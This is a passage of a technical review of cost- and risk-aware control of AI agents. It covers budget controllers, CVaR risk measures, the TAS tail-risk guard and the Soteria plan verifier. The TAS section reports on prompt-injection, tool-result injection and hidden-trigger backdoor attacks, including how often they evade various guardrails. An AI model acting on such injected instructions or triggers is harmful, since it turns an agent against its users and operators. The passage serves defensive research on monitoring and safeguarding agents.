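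Prompting controlled spending poorly, but much of INTENT's advantage over it doesn't depend on looking ahead. When Liu and colleagues removed the simulation and judged only the proposed call, dividing its price by its chance of success, GPT-4.1 mini still had a pass rate of 60.2%. Replacing the trained success predictor with each tool's past success rate gave 62.7%. An operator who records how often each tool works could therefore get most of the benefit with a much simpler system.

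The 50-credit budget in this test covers tool fees but not tokens. INTENT uses 1.70 times as many tokens as the agent without price information and about three times as many as the prompted agent. Liu and colleagues justify leaving tokens out on the grounds that they are quickly getting cheaper, while financial data and satellite images remain expensive. That is reasonable for a 40-cent database query, but for searches that cost a fraction of a cent, the extra tokens could easily cost more than the fees they save.

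The random prices are another limitation. Expensive tools were no better on average than cheap ones, which made it easier to save money by switching to a substitute. In a real market, a premium tool usually costs more because it is better.

### Exploring early and finishing late

INTENT checks whether the agent's plan is affordable but leaves the search for a plan to the agent. The remaining budget can also guide that search. An agent with plenty of money left can follow a doubtful lead, but one that is nearly out of money should finish its most promising line of work.

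The simplest method is to show the model its remaining budget and let it adjust. BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling), a framework that Tengxiao Liu and colleagues published in 2025, does this and adds steps for planning and for checking the work. They found that a larger budget alone doesn't improve a search agent's results. Large models made better use of the extra calls when they could see the budget and had the planning and checking steps. BATS's score of 53.0% in the INTENT test may be too low, because the test capped the number of checks and used one shared budget, while BATS is designed for a separate budget for each tool.

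Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, object that BATS relies on the model to regulate itself and can't abandon a failing line of work halfway through. Their system, BAVT, keeps a tree of partial investigations, where each node is a point the agent has reached and each branch is a further thought or tool call. After every step, the same language model acts as a critic and estimates how much that step added, because models tend to be overconfident when they score their whole progress. If the step added nothing, BAVT tries something different. If it added something, BAVT goes deeper, and once a node's total value passes a threshold, BAVT writes an answer from there.

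The remaining budget determines which node BAVT extends next. If node $i$ has value $V_i$, the chance of choosing it is

$$P(i)=\frac{V_i^{1/r}}{\sum_j V_j^{1/r}}$$

where $r$ is the fraction of the budget that remains, either of tool calls or of tokens, whichever is lower. Take two nodes with values 0.8 and 0.4. At the start, $r=1$ and BAVT picks the better node 67% of the time. With a quarter of the budget left, the exponent is 4 and the better node's chance rises to 94%.

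Li and colleagues tested BAVT on four sets of questions that require facts from several documents. They compared it with parallel sampling, in which the model answers each question repeatedly and independently until the budget runs out, and the most common answer is chosen. With GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model, BAVT answered 33.8% of questions exactly right with at most five tool calls. Parallel sampling reached 19.4% with five calls and 33.4% with twenty. With Qwen3-30B, another open model, BAVT scored 38.6% with five calls, while parallel sampling stayed at about 29% however many calls it had.

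Adding the parts of BAVT one at a time, with a limit of ten calls, shows where the improvement came from. Parallel sampling scored 26.8%. A tree that chose nodes at random scored 21.5%, because it spread the budget over too many dead ends. Adding the critic raised this to 30.9%, and making the choice of node depend on the remaining budget raised it to 38.8%. This last gain is good evidence that the budget belongs in the state, since the model, tools and limit were the same in both versions.

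BAVT's budget rules are more lenient than INTENT's. Each successful tool call counts as one unit, whichever tool is used, and a failed call uses tokens but none of the tool budget. The choice in the retry example therefore doesn't arise in BAVT, because in that example the tools have different prices and a failed call costs as much as a successful one.

Li and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough budget, BAVT will reach its threshold for answering with any probability below 1. The proof assumes that there is a path on which every step adds at least a fixed amount of value. For a path of five steps, with ten nodes to choose from, values between 0.1 and 1 and an exponent of at most 4, the proof requires a budget of more than 1.6 million steps to guarantee a 95% probability. Reaching the threshold means only that the critic rates the evidence as sufficient, so the answer can still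 be wrong.

### Training an agent to keep to a budget

A model can also learn during training to manage its own budget, without a separate controller. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, did this with two small open models, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. Each training run had a budget picked at random from a fixed set, and every turn began with a line giving the total and remaining budget. The budgets limited steps, tool calls or tokens, and the researchers trained a separate model for each kind of limit.

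Untrained models often failed to finish tasks within the budget, even when they were shown it. On AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within a limit of 36 steps and the smaller one completed 19%. Ordinary training on task success helped, but the trained agents still often exceeded the budget.

Lamb and colleagues compared eleven training objectives, most of which penalize overspending. The table shows five of them. The last column shows how far each objective fell below the best one at each budget, averaged across budgets, in percentage points of tasks completed within budget.

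| Objective | Reward for a run | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|
| Trunc | 1 for success, but the run stops at the limit | 7.6 |
| Gate | 1 for success within budget, otherwise 0 | 3.3 |
| Gate-Neg | as Gate, but −1 for any overspending | 6.0 |
| Linear-Mag | 1 for success, minus up to 0.5 as the overspend grows | 14.0 |
| Dual | as Linear-Mag, minus up to 0.5 more for any overspending | 2.9 |

Gate, the same reward that Liu and colleagues wrote down for INTENT, did nearly as well as the most elaborate objective. Most comparisons used a single training run, so the difference between 2.9 and 3.3 is probably not meaningful. The larger gaps are easier to explain. Under Linear-Mag, a success at twice the budget still earns 0.5, while a failure within budget earns nothing, so the reward can favor overspending. Gate-Neg's agents kept to their budgets most reliably, but they seem to have given up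 on some tasks they could have finished. Trunc and Gate differ mainly in whether a training run may continue past the limit. Letting it continue helps, presumably because the model can then learn from its mistakes.

Dual adjusts its extra penalty during training, separately for each budget, and raises it when the agent overspends too often at that budget. A single limit on average spending would be easier to impose, but it would let individual runs go far over budget. For example, nine runs that cost $1 each and one that costs $91 average $10, which meets a $10 average limit even though one user is billed more than nine times that amount. If budgets vary, an agent could also exceed the small ones and offset this by underspending on the large ones.

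The trained agents changed how they worked as well as when they stopped. Under the better objectives, the larger model made about 1.9 tool calls per step with a limit of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with a limit of 32. An agent trained only on task success made about one call per step at every limit, although its prompt also advised it to combine calls. The improvements carried over to budgets that the models hadn't seen in training and to ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

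Liu and colleagues had rejected training for INTENT because the prices and reliability of tools change, so a model would need constant retraining. Lamb and colleagues' results don't settle whether training can work under those conditions. Their agents adapt to a new total budget, but every step, call or token counts the same, so the agents never have to compare a $5 tool with a $15 one. They leave fees and waiting time to future work. Their agents also sometimes exceed their budgets, so an operator with a strict limit still needs a cutoff.

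### Choosing a route in advance

INTENT, BAVT and the trained agents all choose their calls as results come in. If tools are reliable and their costs are known, an agent can plan all its calls beforehand. In *CATP-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a language model to write such plans for image tasks. For example, a plan to describe a picture in German and name the object in it can run a captioning tool and then a translator on one branch, while an object classifier runs on another.

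The model writes a plan as a sequence of special tokens, one for each tool and one for each link between tools, because branching structures are hard for language models to express in ordinary text. It learns through offline reinforcement learning, using a stored collection of plans with known results. The prompt includes each tool's cost for several image sizes, since larger images take longer to process.

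CATP-LLM has no budget. For a finished plan $p$, the quality score is

$$\text{QoP}(p)=w\,P(p)-(1-w)\,C(p)$$

where $P$ is performance on the task, $C$ is a price based on running time and memory, both scaled to the same range, and $w$ is 0.5 by default. A sufficiently good result can therefore justify any price. During training, the model also gets a penalty for the cost of the unfinished plan each time it adds to it. This had a large effect. Without these early penalties, the average price of a plan rose from $0.090 to $0.164, while its performance score rose only from 0.681 to 0.708.

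For CATP-LLM, Wu, Wang and colleagues trained Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, and compared it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had cost information in their prompts but no special training. On tasks that a simple sequence can solve, CATP-LLM's quality score was 0.261, barely above the 0.256 of the best GPT-4 method. On tasks that need branches, CATP-LLM scored 0.192 and its plans ran in 0.73 seconds on average, while that GPT-4 method scored 0.099 and its plans took 1.36 seconds. Branches save time, but they wouldn't reduce the bill if each call is charged separately. The dataset has only ten tools.

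With thousands of tools, even finding the possible routes is hard. In *Feasible is Not Enough*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) present TOPT, which uses a tool graph, a map of which tools can use the outputs of which others. One stage uses reinforcement learning to grow a small part of the graph that is enough for the task, so the language model doesn't have to read the rest. The next stage picks a chain of tools from that part, balancing the number of steps against their cost. The researchers also built a benchmark in which every task has several valid solutions, because a test with one correct chain can't reward a cheaper alternative. On it, they report improvements of 46.21% in task success and 66.34% in how often or how nearly the chosen chain is optimal. These are improvements on their own benchmark, so they can't be compared with INTENT's pass rates.

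If tools can fail, an agent can find the route with the lowest expected cost by dividing each tool's price by its chance of success and then choosing the cheapest route. But that route may not be the one most likely to finish within budget. In the retry example, choosing by expected cost always selects the $15 tool, even when the agent has only $10.

### When prices change during the task

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can find the cheapest sequence of tools without help, and whether they can find a new one when conditions change. The tasks involve travel, such as choosing a hotel that fits a user's preferences. An agent can complete each task with a series of basic tools, which cost 15 to 25 units each, or use combined tools that do several steps at once. A combined tool costs the sum of its parts plus or minus a random amount, so the agent has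 to add up prices to see which combined tools are cheaper. The agent can see the prices, which are new for every task.

Ten models took the test. On tasks of five steps with stable prices, most of them completed the task but chose the wrong route.

| Model | Correct final answer | Exactly the cheapest route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.6% | 59.8% |
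| Qwen3-32B | 90.6% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 13.7% |

A simple greedy rule found the cheapest route 10.8% of the time, so GPT-4o was hardly better at this than a program that doesn't plan ahead. GPT-5's success rate fell below 75% on the longest tasks. A route that costs slightly more than the cheapest one counts as a complete failure, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the agent wasted much money.

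In the dynamic version, the environment changes partway through. The agent is told if a tool is disabled or the user's preferences change, but not if prices change or some of the combined tools are removed. Liu, Qian and colleagues report that performance dropped by around 40% under such changes. When prices changed, GPT-5 found the cheapest route only about 35% of the time. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

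INTENT could also miss a change of this kind. Liu and colleagues tested it with prices up to 50% higher or lower than usual, and it did much better than prompting, but they set those prices before the task began. Once INTENT has accepted a plan, it saves time by approving later calls in that plan without a new forecast, as long as the agent can afford each one. If a later tool doubled in price, INTENT would keep approving calls until one cost more than the remaining budget.

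## Putting a number on the risk of a plan

An agent usually knows the price of a call before making it, but it knows only the possible harms. The same plan may do no damage on 99 runs and wipe out a customer database on the hundredth. To compare plans or enforce a limit on risk, a planner has to turn these possibilities into a single number. Several sensible methods exist, and they can rank the same two plans in opposite orders.

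### Three measures that disagree

Let $L$ be the harm, in dollars, that one run of a plan causes. If outcome $i$ does harm $\ell_i$ with probability $p_i$, the *expected harm* is the average over all outcomes:

$$\mathbb{E}[L]=\sum_i p_i\,\ell_i$$

The *threshold probability* is the chance that harm exceeds some amount $m$, written $\Pr(L>m)$. With $m=0$, it is the chance of any harm.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average harm over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The measure comes from finance, and Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave a formula that makes it easy to compute:

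$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(L)=\min_{v}\Big\{v+\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-v,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of outcomes left out of the average, so $\beta=0.95$ gives the average of the worst 5%. The smallest $v$ that gives the minimum is the *value at risk*, which marks where the worst 5% begins.

Suppose plan P does $100 of harm 1% of the time, and plan Q does $10 of harm 10% of the time.

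| Measure | Plan P | Plan Q | Safer plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $1 | $1 | neither |
| Chance of any harm | 1% | 10% | P |
| Chance of more than $50 of harm | 1% | 0% | Q |
| Average of the worst 5% | $20 | $10 | Q |

In 100 typical runs, P does harm once. Of its worst five runs, one does $100 of harm and four do none, so the average is $20. Q does $10 of harm in each of ten runs, so its worst five average $10. The formula gives the same figures, with its minimum at $v=0$ for P and at $v=10$ for Q.

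A company that allows harm on at most 5% of runs would accept P and reject Q. It would still accept P if the rare accident cost $1 million, because the rule ignores the size of the harm. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) makes the same objection to value at risk, which depends on where the worst losses begin, not on how bad they get.

The right measure depends on how much harm the operator can absorb. Expected harm suits a large company that runs an agent thousands of times a day and can pay for small accidents out of its savings. The average of the worst outcomes is a better guide for a small firm that one bad run could ruin. A threshold suits cases where the size of the harm hardly matters once it has happened, as when any leak of a medical record breaks the law. For harms that an operator won't accept at any probability, an absolute rule is simpler than these measures.

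### Averaging the worst outcomes

A simpler definition of CVaR is the average of all outcomes at or above the value at risk. *SHARP* (2026), a method for comparing language models by the social harm in their answers, defines its main safety measure this way and applies it to the worst 5% of prompts. The definition is sound if harm varies smoothly from one outcome to the next, but it is badly wrong for some other kinds of harm.

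For plan P, though, the value at risk is $0, because 99% of runs do no harm. Every run does at least $0 of harm, so all runs count as the "worst" runs, and their average harm is $1. Q's figure stays at $10, which makes P look ten times safer. Acerbi warned that the simple definition can fail when losses jump from one value to another instead of varying smoothly, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* later worked out the theory for that case. An agent's harms often jump in this way, since a record is either lost or not.

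Acerbi also generalised CVaR. Let $q(u)$ be the level of harm that a fraction $u$ of runs stay within. A *spectral risk measure* is a weighted average of these levels:

$$M_\sigma(L)=\int_0^1 \sigma(u)\,q(u)\,du$$

The weights $\sigma(u)$ must add up to 1, can't be negative, and can't fall as $u$ rises, so a worse outcome never counts for less than a milder one. Equal weights give expected harm. Weights that are zero up to $u=0.95$ and equal after that give CVaR. An operator who cares most about disasters can use weights that rise steeply near $u=1$. Acerbi found no purely financial reason to prefer one set of weights, so the choice expresses the user's attitude to risk.

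A planner estimates these measures from samples. With 200 simulated runs, it can average the worst ten, but this works only if future runs resemble the simulated ones. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a method for controlling CVaR when conditions drift or an adversary changes them. They tested it on investment portfolios and on toxic output from language models. Their guarantee covers the CVaR of a long series of outcomes, so it is useful to a company with a busy agent but is little help in judging whether the next deletion is safe.

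### How small risks add up

A long plan can be dangerous even if every step in it looks safe. Suppose each of 40 steps has a 0.5% chance of doing harm, and the steps are independent. The chance that at least one does harm is

$$1-(1-0.005)^{40}\approx 18.2\%$$

A controller that checks steps one at a time and approves any with a risk of harm below 1% would approve all of them. To keep the chance of harm over the whole plan below 5%, each step's risk would need to be below about 0.13%.

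A plan's expected harm is the sum of the expected harms of its steps, whether or not the steps are independent. If each accident costs $100, the expected harm is 50 cents per step and $20 for the plan. CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, can't simply be added. But one of Acerbi's requirements for a sound risk measure is that the risk of a whole never exceeds the sum of the risks of its parts, and CVaR, correctly defined, meets it. A planner that adds up the CVaRs of the steps therefore gets an upper limit on the CVaR of the plan.

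Threshold rules don't offer this protection. Two independent steps that each have a 4% chance of harm are both within a 5% limit, but together they have a 7.8% chance of harm, which exceeds it.

The 18.2% figure depends on the steps being independent. The next table keeps the 0.5% chance of an accident and the $100 cost of each one, and changes only how the accidents are distributed across runs.

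| How accidents occur | Chance of at least one | Expected harm | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 18.2% | $20 | $137 |
| Never two in one run | 20% | $20 | $100 |
| All 40 together or none | 0.5% | $20 | $400 |

When accidents cluster, most runs are safer but the bad ones are far worse. A planner using a threshold rule would favour the last row, while one using CVaR would reject it first.

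An agent's accidents probably cluster, because its steps share causes. If an agent wrongly assumes that a phone number identifies a customer, it will repeat the mistake on every pair of records. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, warn that a minor early error can cascade into actions with serious effects. Malicious text can act similarly, since it stays in the agent's context after the agent reads it and may influence every later step.

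This also makes the 0.5% doubtful. An estimate for step 30 usually assumes that the first 29 steps went well. If one of them went wrong, the chance of harm at step 30 might be 30%.

Simulating the whole plan with a world model would capture some of this dependence, but it introduces its own errors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that prediction errors can accumulate over a simulated run and that a planner can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A planner that compares many plans by predicted risk may therefore choose one because the model underestimated its risk.

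### A harm limit for the whole run

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, built a controller, TAS, to handle both accumulated harm and rare disasters. It starts each run with a harm limit of 20 points and lowers that limit as the agent's actions use it up.

TAS keeps a *safety state* made up of the user's request, everything the agent has done and seen, and the harm points accumulated so far. These points have the same role as the remaining money when the agent has a budget.

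When the agent proposes an action, TAS samples 200 possible outputs for it from the language model and gives each a harm score. It then takes roughly the worst 5% of the scores and computes a spectral risk measure from them. If $\widehat{M}_t$ is that measure and $\ell_k$ is the score of an earlier step $k$, TAS allows the action when

$$\widehat{M}_t\;\le\;20-\sum_{k<t}\ell_k$$

If the two sides are exactly equal, TAS allows the action and then ends the run. If the risk is too high, TAS rejects the action, restores the safety state from before the proposal, and has the agent choose something else. After several failed attempts (for example, three), it gives a fixed safe response and stops.

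The weights in the risk measure, $\sigma(u)\propto e^u$, rise by only about 5% between $u=0.95$ and $u=1$, so the measure is almost the same as CVaR. For plan P, it would give $20.40 instead of CVaR's $20.

TAS lowers its harm limit only by the harm it has already scored, not by the risks it has accepted, so it can accept the same risk repeatedly. Suppose the limit is 20 points and a step has a 1% chance of a 90-point harm and otherwise no harm. The worst 5% of outcomes average about 18 points, so TAS allows the step. If nothing goes wrong, the limit stays at 20 and TAS allows the same step again. After 40 such steps, the chance of at least one 90-point harm is 33%, even though every check was below the limit. A stricter controller would deduct the 18 points when it accepted the first step, and would then reject the second.

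### What the tests found

Pan and colleagues tested TAS on three benchmarks: Agent Security Bench, Agent-SafetyBench and AgentDojo. They compared it with eleven other defences. Six were simple measures, such as rewording the user's request or adding a reminder of the original task, and five were dedicated safety systems for agents.

In Agent Security Bench, an attacker tries to make the agent do something harmful. The attacker may put malicious instructions in the user's prompt or in a tool's result, or plant a hidden trigger that corrupts the agent's planning. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over Llama3-70B, Qwen2-72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

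| Attack | No defence | Best other defence | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the prompt | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Through tool results | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
| Hidden trigger | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

Without an attack, agents completed 63.6% of tasks with TAS and 61.8% with no defence, so the extra safety didn't make them less useful here. But almost half of the attacks through the prompt still succeeded. With GPT-5.2, the newest of the four models, 48.4% did.

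AgentDojo shows more clearly how much a safety system can reduce an agent's usefulness. With GPT-4o, several defences stopped most attacks, but some of them also kept the agent from doing most of its work.

| Defence on AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 56.7% |
| Progent | 46.5% | 62.7% |
| GuardAgent | 5.0% | 34.9% |
| Sentinel | 5.0% | 10.2% |
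| TAS | 3.9% | 63.3% |

Progent restricts which tool calls the agent may make, GuardAgent uses a second agent to check the first, and Sentinel intercepts sensitive operations. With GPT-5.2, TAS cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 6.8% to 1.4%, and the agent completed about 76% of tasks, almost the same as without a defence. On Agent-SafetyBench, which scores safety from 0 to 1, the four models averaged 0.66 with TAS, 0.60 with Sentinel and 0.40 with no defence.

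An agent with TAS used 2.34 times as much computation as one without a defence, mostly because of the sampling.

Pan and colleagues also removed parts of TAS to see what each contributed. Removing the harm limit raised the average success rate of attacks through the prompt from 45.2% to 85.5%. Replacing the average of the worst outcomes with the average of all outcomes raised it to 78.9%. The second result is weaker evidence for a tail measure than it seems, because the change also made the check more lenient. An average over all samples is never higher than an average over the worst ones, and the limit stayed at 20 points. A fairer test would have lowered the limit for expected harm until the agent completed as many tasks as before. But leniency can't fully explain the result, since the agents also completed fewer tasks when nobody was attacking them.

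Replacing the rising weights with equal ones increased the attack success rate from 45.2% to 62.5% and cut the share of tasks completed from 63.6% to 55.2%. This result is also hard to believe, because the weights differed by only 5%. That version of TAS may have differed in some other way too.

The 20-point limit is a compromise. Pan and colleagues tried limits from 5 to 10,000 points and found that higher limits let through more useful work but also more attacks. They chose 20 points and the worst 5% from tests on the same models and the same kind of attack as in their main results, which may have made those results look a little better than they would on new tasks.

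### What the harm points mean

How well a 20-point limit controls risk depends on how accurately the points measure it. TAS assigns the points by combining fixed rules with a score from a language model, GPT-5 mini. The rules sort each tool call into one of four risk levels, mainly based on words such as "search" or "delete" in the tool's name, and then adjust the score.

| Part of the rule-based score | Effect |
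|---|---|
| Risk level | 0.5 points if low, 2 if medium, 6 if high, 12 if critical |
| Kind of operation | × 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending, 2.2 if irreversible |
| Target outside the organisation | × 1.8 |
| Personal data in the arguments | up to × 2.5 |
| Words such as "payment" in the tool's name | up to 2 points more |

In the example of the duplicate customer records, a call to "delete_record" would count as high risk. If the rules classed it as irreversible, it would get $6 \times 2.2 = 13.2$ points, so one deletion would use most of the limit and a second would exceed it. If the developer had named the tool "merge_records", the call would count as a medium-risk write and get only $2 \times 1.3 = 2.6$ points, even though merging two records can destroy just as much information. A call to "send_email" would count as critical because the name matches two danger words.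 Even a note to a colleague would get at least 21.6 points, which is more than the limit for the whole run. GPT-5 mini's score can raise or lower these points, but it is no more grounded in measured damage than the rules are.

The rules also have no term for the amount at stake. A $10 payment and a $100 payment through the same tool get the same rule-based score, so the rules don't distinguish plan P's accident from plan Q's. GPT-5 mini receives the amount in the arguments and may take it into account, but its instructions define the levels only with phrases such as "moderate risk" and "severe impact". Nobody has shown that a 12-point action does twice the harm of a 6-point one. Without such evidence, an average of the points isn't an estimate of average harm, and the limit of 20 has no meaning outside TAS.

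Pan and colleagues recognise that biased scores are a weakness. To test how much errors matter, they changed 10% of the scores at random. Successful attacks through the prompt rose only from 45.2% to 45.6%, but completed tasks fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. Random errors partly cancel out over 200 samples, whereas a scorer that always underrates merges makes the same error in every sample. Pan and colleagues also report that TAS missed 3.9% of risky cases and wrongly flagged 36.7% of harmless ones. These figures exactly match the attack success rate and the share of unfinished tasks on AgentDojo, so they don't provide separate evidence about the scores.

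The instructions for GPT-5 mini include an optional field for the attacker's goal. If that field was filled in during the tests, the scorer had information that no real operator would have, and the results would overstate how well TAS works in practice.

The sampling has a related weakness, because the 200 outputs come from the language model and reflect the probabilities it assigns. If the model assigns a very high probability to two records belonging to the same customer, the samples may never include the case in which they belong to a father and son. Even if the model assigns the right probability to a danger that occurs once in a thousand runs, 200 samples will usually miss it.

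### What rollback can undo

The rollback in TAS restores the agent's record of the run but not the outside world. This is enough for a rejected action if the check takes place before the tool runs, because TAS only has to discard the proposal. All the protection against an irreversible action, such as sending an email, therefore comes from the check. If the risk score is too low and TAS allows the email, a rollback would remove it from the agent's record, but the recipient would still have it.

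A real rollback needs something in the outside world that can reverse the change, such as a backup or a refundable booking. Qi and colleagues list rollback among the safeguards for an agent, both before and after it acts. The scoring rules in TAS don't account for such preparation, since deleting a record gets the same points whether or not a copy exists. So an agent that followed the better plan for the duplicates and made a backup first would reach its harm limit just as soon as one that didn't.

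Stopping a run can also do harm. Suppose an agent has paid for a non-refundable flight, and TAS then rejects every way of booking the hotel. The fixed safe response adds no new harm points, but the user has a flight and nowhere to stay. Like the one-step rule for valuing tool calls, TAS evaluates only the next action, so it would detect the problem only after the agent had paid for the flight.

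## Checking plans against safety rules

An operator can avoid putting a number on risk by writing down what the agent must never do. The planner then searches only among plans that comply. In the example of the duplicate customer records, the operator might forbid any deletion without a verified backup. A plan either complies with this rule or doesn't, so nobody has to estimate the dollar value of a lost record.

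### Plans that work and plans that are safe

Such rules would be unnecessary if capable models avoided dangerous plans on their own. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do. Its benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 planning tasks for robots. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife near a child. It can leave the knife on the table or shut it in a drawer. Both plans reach the goal, but only the drawer keeps the knife away from the child.

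The model has access to the fact that a child is near the table, but not to the benchmark's formal definition of the danger, under which placing a knife on a table does harm if a child is near that table. A program replays the plan and counts the danger conditions it triggers, so the check doesn't rely on another language model's judgment.

*Feasibility* is the share of tasks on which the model's plan reaches the goal, and *safety* is the share on which it does so without triggering a danger. To measure *safety intention* separately from planning skill, the program supplies whatever a step was missing and checks only for danger, so a model that chooses a drawer but omits the step of opening it still gets credit.

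Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. The 18 open models had between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters. Their feasibility ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but their safety intention only from 38% to 57%. A tenfold increase in size added about 27 percentage points to feasibility and 4.5 to safety intention. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best planner, failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but produced a dangerous one on more than 28%. GPT-5 had the best safety score, but nearly one in five of its working plans were dangerous.

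The contrast between the two trends may be somewhat exaggerated. The program skips any action that doesn't exist in the task, so a garbled plan that does nothing triggers no danger and counts as well intended. This would inflate the weakest models' scores for safety intention. A manual check of 50 plans agreed with the program every time, which provides some reassurance. Three proprietary reasoning models scored 71% to 81% on safety intention, so models can improve on this measure, though size alone did little for the open models. All 23 models date from 2025 or earlier.

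### From a written rule to a blocked call

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, present a system that checks an agent's plan before execution and each tool call during it. A rule in Soteria is a logical formula about the trajectory. In similar notation, the backup rule could read

$$\forall c{:}\text{Delete}\;\;\exists b{:}\text{Backup}\;\;\exists v{:}\text{Verify}.\;\; b\prec v\prec c\;\wedge\; c.\text{id}\in b.\text{ids}\;\wedge\; v.\text{copy}=b.\text{result}\;\wedge\; v.\text{result}=\text{true}$$

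The sign $\prec$ means "comes before". Every deletion $c$ must follow a backup $b$ that includes the record, and between the two, a check $v$ must have found that copy sound. The formula makes explicit some choices that the English sentence leaves unclear. For example, this version still permits the deletion if a colleague edits the record after the backup, even though the copy is then out of date.

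Each tool also needs a contract, which states what inputs the tool accepts and what it guarantees about its output. A language model drafts the rules and contracts from policy documents and tool descriptions, and people then check and correct the drafts. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of their three benchmarks.

Before it acts, the agent writes its plan as a kind of flowchart, with tool calls and the conditions for taking each branch. For one doubtful record, the plan might be to back up, verify the copy, and then delete if the check succeeded or stop if it failed. Dafny, a program that proves statements about code, examines every path through the flowchart to check whether each call has valid inputs, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every path satisfies every rule. To check the rules, it keeps an imaginary log of the calls along each path. If a plan goes straight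 from backup to deletion, the proof fails because the log contains a deletion but no verification. The agent learns which rule failed and tries again, up to eight times.

Long plans often fail this test, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling a booking. In one comparison, 65 of 68 plans passed with the library, and 38 of 60 without it. If no plan passes completely, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and warns the agent about the rules that plan has not been proven to follow.

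The agent can depart from the plan during execution, so a monitor checks each tool call before it runs. If the agent tries to delete a record without verifying the copy, the monitor blocks the call and reports which rule it would break. The agent also sees the rest of the plan, where verification is the next step. If the verification then fails, the plan's branch for that case ends the run with the record intact. For high-stakes work, an operator can choose a strict mode that permits only the calls in the plan.

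The advance check matters most for rules about what the agent must do later, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor can block a call, but it can't make the agent carry out the follow-up. The proof requires the follow-up on every path. It doesn't prevent the traveller in the earlier example from ending up with a non-refundable flight and no hotel, because a valid plan may end in a "cannot proceed" state. The operator would need a separate rule, such as confirming that a hotel is available before paying for the flight.

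### What Soteria achieved and what it cost

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. The agent served a simulated customer in 50 airline and 114 retail tasks. The other 43 tasks, from a collection of long tasks called Toolathlon, involved files, documents and command-line work. They compared Soteria with three other safety systems and with an agent that had no guardrail. The table shows the results for the strongest model and one of the smaller ones.

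| Model and tasks | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, no guardrail | Soteria | Cost per task, no guardrail | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.318 | $0.796 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.370 | $0.640 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.972 | $0.431 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, airline | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% | $0.031 | $0.125 |
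| GPT-5.4 mini, retail | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% | $0.036 | $0.154 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% | $0.045 | $0.033 |

Soteria had no violations, so all its completed tasks count as successes. He and colleagues report that its average success rate is 1.7 times that of the best alternatives, and conclude that safety and usefulness "need not be traded off". Across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, Soteria's success rate averages 46.9%, compared with 27.5% for the best alternative in each.

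These figures count a completed task as a failure if the agent broke a rule. If only completion counts, the agent without a guardrail averages 37.6%, so Soteria's advantage falls to a factor of 1.25. The trade-off on Toolathlon was fewer completed tasks. With Soteria, Opus completed 8 of the 43 instead of 13, and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 4 instead of 7.

Whether a violation should make a successful run count as a failure depends on the rule. Cancelling a ticket that the airline's policy protects is a real failure. But many of the Toolathlon rules are precautions, such as listing a folder before writing to it. An agent that skips this step and writes the correct file has done no damage, yet it gets no credit.

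The absence of violations is less informative than it looks, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that define a violation. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

Much of the gain in usefulness seems to come from having a plan. In the retail tasks, Opus without a guardrail often looked up everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made the change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. The formal proof had a smaller effect. When He and colleagues built up Soteria in stages on the airline tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, adding verification to a plain plan reduced violations from 27 to 24 and left the success rate at 32%. Adding sub-plans raised the success rate to 38%, and adding the monitor raised it to 62%.

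A simpler monitor may do nearly as well on some tasks. In five repeated runs on airline tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% success when limited to three planning retries. AgentSpec, which checks calls against rules but doesn't write a plan, averaged 48.0%, and the margins of error overlapped. However, AgentSpec broke rules on about 9% of tasks.

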